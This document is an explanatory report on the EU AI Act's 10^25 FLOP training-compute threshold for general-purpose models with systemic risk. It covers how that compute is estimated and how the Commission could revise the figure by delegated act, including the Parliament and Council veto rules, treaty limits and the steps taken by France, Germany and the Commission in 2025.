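# Revising the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold by delegated act

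## What the 10^25 threshold does and why the law expects it to change

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. Much of the Act covers particular uses of AI, from banned practices to high-risk applications. Chapter V covers the general-purpose models themselves, and its threshold of 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations largely determines which developers have the heaviest duties. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication.

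A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many different systems. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from the European Commission (the EU's executive), cites the Act's rule of thumb that a model probably qualifies as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on a large amount of data.

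Every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company or other body that develops it and places it on the EU market, has basic duties to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (systemic-risk models for short) must also evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the basic duties, unless it is a systemic-risk model.

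### How a model enters the class

Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models. A model is also classified this way if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Nobody can measure high-impact capabilities directly, so the law presumes that a model has them if a provider uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation that amended other parts of the Act, did not change the article. Formally, evaluators could also use benchmarks and other indicators to show that a model qualifies under the first route. In practice compute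 dominates, so much so that the European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the whole route the "compute threshold condition".

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. The second trigger matters because companies book chips long before a large training run starts, so they usually know well in advance how much computation they will use. The provider may contest the classification when it submits the notification. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it must offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification.

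This test is demanding. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) stresses that a provider must show that a risk is absent, not just mitigated, which is hard when some abilities emerge only after training or in use. It adds that the Commission has wide discretion in judging whether a model matches "the most advanced models". Article 3(65), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider whose model crossed the threshold but plainly trails the leading models could therefore still argue that it lacks the capabilities from which such a risk would have to come. More providers will be able to make this argument the longer the threshold stays fixed while the leading models improve.

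The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP and the presumption does not apply. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the number of users. The provider may ask for a reassessment, but only on new grounds and no sooner than six months after the decision. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current.

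### Counting the operations

The Act counts every operation that goes into training one model, however long the training takes. People often mistake this total for a speed. Deutsch (2023), for example, described the threshold in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* as ten trillion trillion operations "per second", which would measure how fast a computer runs.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives several reasons for basing a threshold on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. Outsiders can check it against hardware records without seeing the model's design. It also tracks cost, so the rules apply to the developers with the most resources. Finally, it is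 loosely correlated with ability. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute tended to be better at predicting the next piece of text. The study found that compute predicts average performance over many tasks fairly well, but does not reliably predict performance on any single task.

There are two common ways to estimate the total. One starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they actually reach and the running time. The other starts from the model, and for ordinary language models it comes down to a short formula:

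C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters that are active for each piece of text, and D is the number of tokens, the words or word fragments the model learns from. Training takes approximately 6 operations per active parameter per token. To process a token, the model uses each active parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training software then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four.

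Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and it learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold, so the presumption covers it.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on almost as much text, 14.8 trillion tokens. But the model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a small part of its network, about 37 billion parameters.

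6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. The outcome depends on the choice of N. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, and using that figure in the formula by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

The formula estimates only the compute used in the main training run. Under Recital 111 of the Act, compute used for later fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data also counts, so a provider close to the threshold needs a fuller count. The two models above are far enough from the threshold that modest additions would not move either across it.

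### Where the number came from

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules aimed at general-purpose models. It dealt with uses of AI and expected the makers of underlying models only to cooperate with the companies that built on them. The Council, representing the member states' governments, settled its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. The European Parliament had more time to react, and in June 2023 it adopted a position with direct obligations for what it called foundation models. Whether to regulate the developers of these models at all became one of the most heavily lobbied questions in the final negotiations.

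A compute threshold came into those talks late. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, traces the idea of an exact figure partly to a July 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation, which offered 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple cut-off. On the eve of the last round, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from a non-profit group that favoured binding rules, reported that the figures under discussion ranged from 10^21 to 10^26, a hundred-thousandfold difference.

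The last round of negotiations opened on the afternoon of 6 December 2023. France, Germany and Italy had pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, but Agence Europe reported that negotiators settled the question of general-purpose models within the first 22 hours, largely as the Parliament wanted. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) noted that a compromise text setting the threshold at 10^25 was circulating by 7 December. The political deal on the whole Act, reached on 8 December, included the right of rebuttal. Kutterer compares this right to the procedure that lets large platforms contest "gatekeeper" status under the EU's Digital Markets Act, and suggests that legislators may have included it because so little was known about the risks peculiar to highly capable models.

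Erben and colleagues infer that 10^25 was "likely" chosen to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. Estimates from the time fit that reading. The Future Society put GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the threshold. It counted two private-sector models above the threshold, one from OpenAI and one from the start-up Inflection, and marked the second as unconfirmed. It counted another eight between 10^24 and 10^25. Experts told Deutsch that GPT-4 was the only model that would qualify automatically. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, named GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini, and "perhaps one or two other models". All these counts rest on outside estimates, because leading developers had largely stopped publishing their training compute, but they agree that very few models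 exceeded the threshold.

Hacker thought the class of models above the threshold was too small. Two days after the deal, he asked the Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24 by delegated act, the instrument it can use to amend the number. Others expected the class to grow even if the threshold stayed the same. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, observed that few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, while many companies, some of them European, had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than its lawmakers anticipated.

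Cost estimates for a model at the threshold vary widely, mainly because they cover different things. The Commission estimates tens of millions of euros for training. The Future Society's estimate is about €234 million, but that includes chips, other hardware and a year of salaries. A determined and well-funded company could reach the threshold at either cost. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

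### Recital 111 and the "initial" threshold

The legislators intended the threshold to change. Recitals are the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law. They are not binding themselves, but courts and officials use them to interpret the articles. Recital 111 describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", based on the state of the art when the Act entered into force. It calls the threshold "initial" and says it should change over time to reflect technological and industrial developments, such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Article 51(3) gives the Commission the task of making these changes.

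Under the recital, benchmarks and indicators of model capability should supplement the compute threshold, and the AI Office should consult scientists, industry, civil society and other experts on both. The resulting measures should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. This is a higher standard than the one applied to compute, which was included as a relevant approximation. The measures may also take into account how a provider will place the model on the market or how many people it may affect.

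Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, the largest training runs become ten times larger every seventeen to twenty months. A fixed threshold at about half of GPT-4's training compute will, within a few years, be far below the compute of the leading models and cover many that are not among the most advanced. More efficient hardware adds to this effect by making a 10^25 FLOP training run affordable to more companies.

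Algorithmic improvements create pressure in the opposite direction. As developers learn to get the same ability from less computation, a model can match GPT-4 while staying under the threshold, so a regulator who wanted to keep covering models of GPT-4's ability would have to lower it. The recital includes both pressures but does not specify which should prevail. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities leans towards raising the threshold, since it compares each model with the most advanced ones instead of fixing a level of ability. The Commission has read it that way. In its questions and answers, it wrote that any update should ensure the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models", and it mentioned changing the value or adding further thresholds as ways to do this.

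## How a delegated act would change the threshold, and who can stop it

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a binding measure that amends or supplements non-essential parts of an EU law under a power granted by that law. The Parliament and the Council then have a few months to object. If neither does, the new figure replaces the old one in the Act. A delegated act is much harder to stop than an ordinary amendment, because it fails only if one institution assembles a majority against it, while an ordinary amendment needs a majority in favour in both.

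### What Article 51(3) requires

Under Article 51, as quoted on the European Commission's page for it, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to "amend the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators". It must do this "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art".

"Shall adopt" reads as an order. In 2016 the Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed on model clauses for powers of this kind, which let drafters choose between "shall adopt" and "is empowered to adopt" (EU Monitor, *Annexes to COM(2015)216*, 2016). The AI Act uses both, and under Article 52(4) the Commission only "is empowered" to update the criteria for designating individual models. Because the two versions appear in neighbouring articles, a court would probably give weight to the difference, even though drafters may not always choose between them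 carefully.

The power to "amend the thresholds" in paragraphs 1 and 2 is ambiguous, because only paragraph 2 contains a number. Paragraph 1 sets out the two routes into the systemic-risk class: high-impact capabilities and designation by the Commission. The phrase could let the Commission rewrite those routes, or it could be loose drafting that covers only the level of capability that counts as high-impact and the 10^25 figure used as a proxy for it. The narrower reading is safer because the definition of high-impact capabilities is in Article 3, which the Commission has no power to amend, and because a delegated act that changed the basic criteria for the class would run into the treaty limits described below.

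The phrase "supplement benchmarks and indicators" refers back to paragraph 1(a), under which evaluators may use benchmarks to show that a model has high-impact capabilities. The Act does not name any benchmarks, so the Commission would be writing the first ones.

"When necessary" makes the order conditional. The legislators cited algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could make a change necessary, but gave no test for deciding when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. They also set no deadline or review interval. The 2026 amendments to the Act do set a deadline for certain other delegated acts. A new Article 2(13) on high-risk systems, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires the Commission to adopt them "by 2 August 2027".

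Article 52(4) gives the Commission a separate power to update Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating individual models. These include the size of a model and its training data, its training compute, its benchmark results and its number of users. Updating the list could change which models the Commission can designate, but it would not change the presumption at 10^25 FLOP.

### Whether a court could make the Commission act

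The words "shall" and "when necessary" require the Commission to adopt a delegated act when one is needed, but the Commission is the first to judge whether it is. If the Parliament, the Council or a member state thinks the Commission has failed in this duty, it can sue under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It must first call on the Commission to act and give it two months to respond. Private companies and campaign groups have much narrower access to the courts, because a delegated act is a general rule and not a decision owed to any one of them.

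The Commission lost such a case in 2015, when the EU's General Court ruled in *Sweden v Commission* (case T-521/14) that it had unlawfully failed to adopt delegated acts. EU legislators had ordered it to adopt them by 13 December 2013, with scientific criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission had argued that it first had to finish an impact assessment.

That precedent is of limited help to anyone suing over 10^25. Sweden could point to a deadline, whereas a claimant under Article 51(3) would have to prove that a change has become necessary, which is a technical judgment about the state of the art. Judges are reluctant to make such judgments themselves. In a ruling on green investment rules, the EU General Court (2025) restated the usual standard, under which a court reviewing an institution's complex assessments, where the institution has wide discretion, looks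 for factual errors, manifest errors of assessment and misuse of power, and does not substitute its own view. It added that the Commission has wide discretion when it exercises delegated powers.

Two claimants could also rely on the same sentence to demand opposite changes, because cheaper hardware and better algorithms are reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions. While experts disagree about the direction, a court would struggle to find that the Commission made a manifest error by leaving the threshold unchanged. Even a successful claimant would win only a declaration that the Commission must act, not a particular figure. The duty probably matters more in politics, where members of the Parliament can ask the Commission to explain why it thinks no change is necessary.

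### From draft to entry into force

Article 97 of the AI Act contains the main rules. The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission set out the practical details in the Common Understanding on Delegated Acts, which they attached to their 2016 Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making.

The Commission's staff write a draft and must send it to experts chosen by each member state, early enough for them to prepare. After each meeting with the experts, the staff must explain how they intend to use the comments. If the staff change the substance of the draft, the experts get another chance to comment. The Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time as the national experts and can send their own people to the meetings. The experts have no vote, and the Commission may disregard their advice.

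The Commission also committed in the 2016 agreement to consult the public before it adopts delegated acts. It normally posts the draft online for four weeks so anyone can comment. If it expects significant economic or social effects, it must also carry out an impact assessment, which can delay the draft by many months.

The Commission then formally adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council at the same time. Each has three months to object, compared with the standard two months under the Common Understanding. Either can extend the period by another three months. The period starts only when both have received the text in all the EU's official languages. It cannot start during the holidays, because under the Common Understanding the Commission does not send delegated acts between 22 December and 6 January or between 15 July and 20 August.

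If the period passes without an objection, the Commission publishes the act in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The act enters into force on the twentieth day after publication unless it sets another date. Parliament and the Council can shorten the objection period by both announcing early that they will not object. The Commission cannot use the Common Understanding's urgency procedure, under which an act applies at once and lapses if either institution later objects, because that procedure is available only where the legislators have provided for it, and Article 97 does not.

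The table gives an invented but realistic calendar for a draft that is ready in January 2027.

| Step | Nobody extends the period | One institution extends it |
|---|---|---|
| Commission sends the draft to national experts, the Parliament and the Council, and opens public feedback | 11 January 2027 | 11 January 2027 |
| Public feedback closes | 8 February 2027 | 8 February 2027 |
| Commission adopts the act | 24 March 2027 | 24 March 2027 |
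| Parliament and Council have every language version | 1 April 2027 | 1 April 2027 |
| Objection period ends | 1 July 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| Commission publishes the act | 8 July 2027 | 8 October 2027 |
| Act enters into force | 28 July 2027 | 28 October 2027 |

The formal steps take six and a half to nine and a half months. A small delay at the wrong time can add weeks. If the translations were ready only on 15 July 2027, the Commission would have to wait until 21 August to send the act. The objection period would then run until 21 November, or until 21 February 2028 with an extension.

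If training compute keeps growing fourfold to fivefold a year, as Erben and colleagues measured up to 2024, the compute used in the largest training runs would more than double between the draft and the July date, and at least triple by the October date. If the Commission wants the threshold to be right on the day it takes effect, it has to base the draft on how large it expects training runs to be by then.

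### The term of the power, and how to withdraw it

The Commission has this power for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the term ends, or by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the term ends, or by about the start of May 2029.

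Either institution can also revoke the power at any time. According to the Council of the EU's *Implementing and delegated acts*, it can do so even before the Commission has presented any delegated acts. The Common Understanding requires it to notify the other two institutions a month ahead. Revocation does not affect acts already in force.

The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change this procedure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) replaces three paragraphs of Article 97, mainly to add two unrelated powers, under Articles 2(13) and 30(2), to the existing lists. Those two powers have a five-year term starting on 27 July 2026. The power under Article 51(3) keeps its 2024 start date and three-month objection period.

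### How real the veto is

Under Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016), the Parliament can object to a delegated act only if more than half of all its members vote to do so, and the Council needs a qualified majority. The Parliament now has 720 seats, so an objection needs 361 votes, and abstentions and absences have the same effect as votes against it.

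The Council needs a larger majority to object to a delegated act than to pass a normal law. It can adopt a Commission proposal with the votes of 55% of member states, if they represent 65% of the EU's population. Because an objection isn't based on a Commission proposal, the treaty requires 72% of member states, with the same share of the population. That is 20 of the 27 states, so a delegated act survives if eight don't support the objection. France, Germany and Italy, which resisted binding rules for these models in 2023, would need 17 more governments to stop a delegated act that lowered the threshold.

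Neither the Parliament nor the Council can amend a delegated act. In every outcome listed in EU Monitor's *Procedure for delegated acts*, the act either takes effect as the Commission wrote it or does not take effect. Suppose the Commission adopted a threshold of 10^26 and most members of the Parliament preferred 5 × 10^25. They could choose only between 10^26 and the existing 10^25, which some of them might like even less. Their chance to bargain comes earlier, while the Commission is still consulting on the draft and wants to avoid an objection.

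Objections sometimes succeed. In March 2019 the Commission adopted rules on cooperative intelligent transport systems, which let vehicles and roadside equipment exchange warnings by radio. The Council had until 13 May to object. A Council of the EU note of 6 May, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.3.2019* (2019), records that only two delegations raised legal and technological concerns at the first meeting, though some others shared them. In joint comments, Bulgaria, Denmark and Spain then asked for more time and a written opinion from the Council's legal service. A majority of governments supported this, and on 8 May the Council extended the deadline to 13 July.

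As late as a meeting on 26 June, only seven delegations intended to object, while four supported the act and a large number were undecided, according to a second Council of the EU note with the same title. Eight days later, the member states' ambassadors found that they had the majority required to object. Agence Europe's *EU Council confirms objection to delegated act* (2019) put the number of opposing states at 21. That was the minimum for an objection, which needed 72% of the EU's then 28 members. The Council formally rejected the act on 8 July, five days before the deadline.

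The Parliament could also have blocked the same act but did not. Agence Europe's *MEPs adopt objection to delegated act* reported that the transport committee backed an objection by 16 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions. The objection then failed in the full Parliament. Parltrack's *Deployment and operational use of cooperative intelligent transport systems* (2019), a record compiled from parliamentary data, dates the plenary vote to 17 April, and its final entry states that the Parliament did not object.

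Something similar happened in 2022, when the Commission used a delegated act to add some gas and nuclear projects to the EU taxonomy, an official list of economic activities that count as environmentally sustainable. Parliament's committees for economic affairs and for the environment backed an objection, according to EU Law Live, but it failed in the full Parliament on 6 July. *Taxonomy*, the European Parliament's press release, gives the result as 278 votes for objecting and 328 against, with 33 abstentions. The objectors needed 353 votes, a majority of the 705 seats Parliament then had, and would have fallen short even if everyone who abstained had joined them.

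HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 111(3)* (2022) shows which groups left the objection short of votes. The Greens voted 66 to 0 for it and the Social Democrats 100 to 21. But the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, voted 114 to 37 against, the liberals of Renew Europe 59 to 27 against, and none of the 62 European Conservatives and Reformists who took part supported it. In the Council, 20 of the 27 governments would have had to reject the act, as NEI Magazine noted at the time. Too few did, the deadline passed on 11 July, and the act has applied since January 2023.

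Two cases are a small sample, and neither concerned AI, but they fit the voting arithmetic. A modest change to the compute threshold would almost certainly survive if only some governments and one wing of the Parliament opposed it. An objection becomes plausible when governments share a legal doubt, as they did in 2019, even if they disagree about the policy. The limits on the Commission's power therefore matter well before anyone goes to court.

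### What the treaty allows the Commission to change

Governments that fail to block a delegated act politically can still ask the courts to annul it. Austria did so with the taxonomy act, but the General Court dismissed its case on 10 September 2025 (Court of Justice of the EU, *Austria’s action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas*, 2025). By then the act had been in use for more than two and a half years.

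Article 290 allows the Parliament and the Council to delegate only the "non-essential elements" of a law, and requires them to define explicitly the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegated power. *The legal framework for delegated and implementing powers* (Chamon, 2021) examines how the requirement that delegated elements be non-essential relates to the requirement that the delegation be specific.

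The leading case on what counts as essential is *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10), which concerned patrols at the EU's sea borders. In 2010 the Council supplemented an existing border law with rules on how guards could stop and search ships and where they could take the people on board. The Parliament challenged the rules, and the Court of Justice annulled them in 2012. The Court reasoned that such rules must be left to the legislators because they require political choices that weigh conflicting interests and can seriously interfere with fundamental rights. The case arose under an older delegation procedure, but courts apply the same test to Article 290.

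Nearly every regulatory decision favours somebody, so the test would be unworkable if any political disagreement were enough to meet it. In the taxonomy case, Austria argued that adding nuclear energy was an essential matter because it was so political and controversial. The court rejected that argument, according to Linklaters' *EU General Court upholds Commission's classification of nuclear energy*. Proskauer, another law firm, reports that the court classed the taxonomy's technical screening criteria, the detailed conditions an activity must meet, as non-essential.

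A second line of cases separates amending a law from supplementing it. The Commission had a power to supplement the law behind the Connecting Europe Facility, an EU infrastructure fund, by specifying priorities for transport spending. It wrote them into an annex of that law, and the Court of Justice annulled the delegated act in 2016 (C-286/14, *Parliament v Commission*). The Court held that a power to supplement lets the Commission fill in detail the legislators left open, but only in a separate act. To modify or repeal what the legislators wrote, the Commission needs a power to amend, which again covers only the non-essential parts.

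Changing the number, say from 10^25 to 10^26, is the easiest case. It amends the wording of Article 51(2), which the Commission may do because Article 51(3) includes a power to amend. The legislators described the aim, named the threshold and called it "initial" in Recital 111. The figure also resembles a technical screening criterion, in that it determines who is covered, sometimes controversially, but implements a principle that the legislators settled themselves. The Commission could still set the number too high or too low. At 10^30, no known model would qualify and the presumption would have no effect. At 10^22, the law would presume that hundreds of ordinary models match the most advanced ones, which contradicts the definition in Article 3. The Commission has wide discretion between those extremes.

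It is harder to judge whether the Commission could lawfully adopt a formula that updates the threshold automatically. For example, it might set the threshold at one-tenth of the training compute of the largest model on the market. If that model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and it would rise to 2 × 10^26 when a rival trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP. There is a reasonable argument that this would be lawful. The power to amend a threshold is not obviously limited to replacing one fixed number with another, and a formula would reflect the state of the art, which is the stated aim, better than a figure that is out of date within two years. The Parliament and the Council would also have had the chance to object to the formula itself.

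If a delegated act made the threshold self-adjusting, the Parliament and the Council could object only once, before the act took effect. In *Delegation of rulemaking powers to the European Commission post-Lisbon*, van der Mei describes their control over delegated acts as "ex post", because they decide whether to let an act take effect after the Commission has adopted it. Later changes to the threshold would happen without the expert consultation, notification or objection period. Revoking the Commission's power would not stop these changes, since under Article 97 revocation leaves existing acts in force. To halt a faulty formula, the Parliament and the Council would have to pass a new law, which would require a Commission proposal, or persuade the Commission to adopt another delegated act.

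A formula also has to be predictable, because providers have only two weeks to notify the Commission and need to know where the threshold is. Leading developers mostly keep their training compute secret, so if the formula depended on the largest training run, the AI Office would have to estimate it. The AI Office would then in effect be setting the threshold, and a company could argue that it had no power to do so. A schedule of fixed numbers would avoid most of this problem. If the act set the threshold at 10^26 from 2028 and 3 × 10^26 from 2029, for example, the Parliament and the Council could see every figure before deciding whether to object. No EU court has ruled on a self-adjusting threshold under this Act, but the legal risk is low for a schedule of fixed numbers, moderate for a formula that uses public data, and high for one that depends on confidential estimates.

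Removing the compute test is the most doubtful of the three. In its favour, the Court of Justice has said that a power to amend can include a power to repeal. One can also argue that the legislators chose high-impact capabilities as the principle, that compute is only a proxy for them, and that replacing it with a better proxy is a technical matter.

The wording of Article 51(3) weighs against using a delegated act to abolish the threshold. It lets the Commission amend the thresholds so that they reflect the state of the art, which suggests that a threshold must remain. The presumption tied to the threshold also shifts the burden of proof to the provider and, in practice, triggers the duty to notify. Deciding whether developers or regulators should bear that burden looks much more like a choice between conflicting interests than choosing a number does. The safer course would be to ask the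 Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

Without that, the Commission could still move partway towards capability tests by keeping the compute threshold and using its power to supplement to specify benchmarks for judging high-impact capabilities under paragraph 1(a). After the Connecting Europe judgment, it would have to put these benchmarks in a separate act, not insert them into Article 51. It is less clear whether a high benchmark score could create a second legal presumption, because the presumption in paragraph 2 applies only to training compute. The Commission could find some support for a second presumption in the phrase "thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2". A cautious drafter would treat the scores as evidence, so that the Commission or the AI Office would still have to prove that each model has high-impact capabilities.

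### What the Commission can do without a delegated act

The Commission can publish guidelines on how it reads the Act, including which operations count towards training, without approval from the Parliament or the Council. This can matter for a model near the threshold. If a provider has counted 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the guidelines exclude a tenth of that computation, the total drops to 9.9 × 10^24 and the presumption no longer applies. But guidelines are not binding law. They cannot replace 10^25 with another figure or exclude operations that plainly belong to the "cumulative amount of computation" in Article 51(2). Courts ultimately decide what that phrase means.

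If algorithmic progress gave a model below the threshold the abilities of a larger one, the Commission could designate it as a systemic-risk model under Article 52(4) without changing the threshold. It would have to do this one model at a time, giving reasons based on Annex XIII that the provider could challenge in court. This is manageable for a handful of unusual models, but it would be a slow substitute for lowering the threshold, and if a developer's next model were even smaller, the Commission would have to make a new decision to cover it.

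Releasing a model above the threshold is harder. The Commission can do so if the provider rebuts the classification, but the text of Article 52 on the European Commission's website reserves this for exceptional cases. A model that is distinctive only because dozens of others have overtaken it does not fit that description well. The Commission has no general power to exempt every model between 10^25 and some higher figure, so it has to raise the threshold if it wants to release a whole group of older or middling models from the presumption, and not just those whose providers apply.

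## What the EU institutions have done about a revision since 2025

France and Germany have both asked for a revision, and the Commission has accepted in general terms that the threshold should change. As of early December 2026, the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission did not appear to have published a draft delegated act to change it.

### France's request and the Commission's first response

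Philipp Hacker had asked the Commission to use its power to revise the threshold within days of the 2023 deal on the Act. In a paper dated 20 January 2025, France asked the Commission to update the threshold, and the criteria and indicators for classifying systemic-risk models, by 2 August, when the rules for general-purpose models would start to apply. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) obtained the paper for the regulatory news service MLex and reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that France considered the review urgent.

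The threshold was one item in France's long list of ideas for simplifying EU law. France also wanted a "legislative pause" in which the Commission would concentrate on helping companies apply existing laws. A pause is compatible with changing the threshold, because a delegated act can do that without reopening the Act. France was more willing to add rules for large foreign companies, and suggested extending the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for dominant platforms, to the whole AI value chain. Bertuzzi and Comte note that the French economy ministry was trying to promote AI start-ups such as Mistral AI.

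The Commission could barely have met the August deadline. A delegated act takes about six and a half months to go from finished draft to entry into force, even if neither the Parliament nor the Council extends the objection period. France's paper was dated almost exactly that long before the deadline, so the Commission would have needed a draft ready that same day. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had only begun assembling outside experts on the classification of models in September 2024, and their work ran until June 2025.

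The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose chatbot became widely known in January 2025, said that it had built its model at a fraction of its competitors' cost. By the usual formula, the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 was about a third of the threshold. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, asked the Commission what this meant for the Act. It published the reply from spokesperson Thomas Regnier in the spring of 2025, in *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. Regnier said that developers had probably trained "large numbers of models" with more compute than the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He said that the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks and indicators of capability should supplement it.

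Regnier did not say whether the threshold should rise or fall. The first development he cited is a reason to raise it, and the second is a reason to lower it. Out-Law said an increase would fit the Commission's wider promise to cut red tape, which followed criticism of EU technology rules from the former central banker Mario Draghi and the US vice-president, JD Vance. A reduction would account for the fact that other developers were likely to copy DeepSeek's methods.

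Regnier also mentioned designation, which suggests that the Commission could raise the threshold to exempt weaker models and still designate efficient ones individually, as long as there were few models like DeepSeek's.

On 24 March 2025, the member states had a chance to discuss a revision of the threshold at the AI Board, a body of national representatives that advises on how to apply the Act. According to the minutes (European Commission, *AI Board meeting*, 2025), the AI Office presented its planned guidelines on general-purpose models, and its safety team gave a technical briefing on recent developments in AI. The minutes contain no discussion of the threshold, but this is weak evidence that nobody raised it, because members agreed at the same meeting that anyone who wanted their position on record would have to say so explicitly.

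### The briefing planned for September 2025

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported on 30 July that France and Germany had both pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already has a rebuttal procedure, though a demanding one.

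According to Bertuzzi, the Commission intended to use an AI Board meeting on 18 September to tell the member states about its plan to update the threshold. This went further than Regnier's statement in the spring because it implied that officials were working on a change. The AI Board was a natural place to start because its advisory role includes discussing draft delegated acts.

The Commission also preferred to keep the threshold out of its broader reform of EU digital law. This may have been because the Parliament and the Council could rewrite Article 51 in a legislative reform, but could only accept or reject the Commission's figure in a delegated act.

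Three days after that report, on 2 August 2025, the rules for general-purpose models began to apply with the threshold still at 10^25.

The September meeting seems not to have taken place. The European Commission's list of AI Board meetings shows none between 30 June and 24 October 2025. ERTICO, a European transport-technology association, republished part of the Commission's account of the October meeting. The Commission's immediate priorities at that meeting included a package of amendments to the AI Act, a help desk for companies and a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. Members also heard about the first months of the rules for general-purpose models. The threshold could have come up under that item, but it is unclear whether the Commission ever gave its planned briefing.

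### New studies and a German proposal

In early October 2025 the Commission published some of the groundwork for a revision. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reported on 13 October that the Commission's Joint Research Centre had released six studies the week before. One was the study of training compute thresholds by Erben and colleagues. Three others covered how to identify high-impact capabilities, the use of safety benchmarks and how many people a model reaches, all of which could help decide which models belong in the systemic-risk class. The other two examined what makes a model general-purpose and when a modified model counts as a new one.

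Outside experts wrote the six studies, which do not bind the Commission. The Joint Research Centre said it expected them to inform policy under the Act and that the AI Office had worked closely with the project. Their publication also removed one reason to wait, because the Commission had said in March 2025 that the AI Office would draw on this research when it clarified how it would classify systemic-risk models.

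Germany sent its own position paper on 23 October. Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2025) reported that the German government wanted to change the AI Act and two data laws to make them clearer and reduce the overlap between them. heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*, an undated article that appears to describe the same paper, reported that Germany also proposed revising the systemic-risk criteria for deciding whether a model has high-impact capabilities. Those criteria had until then rested mainly on training compute.

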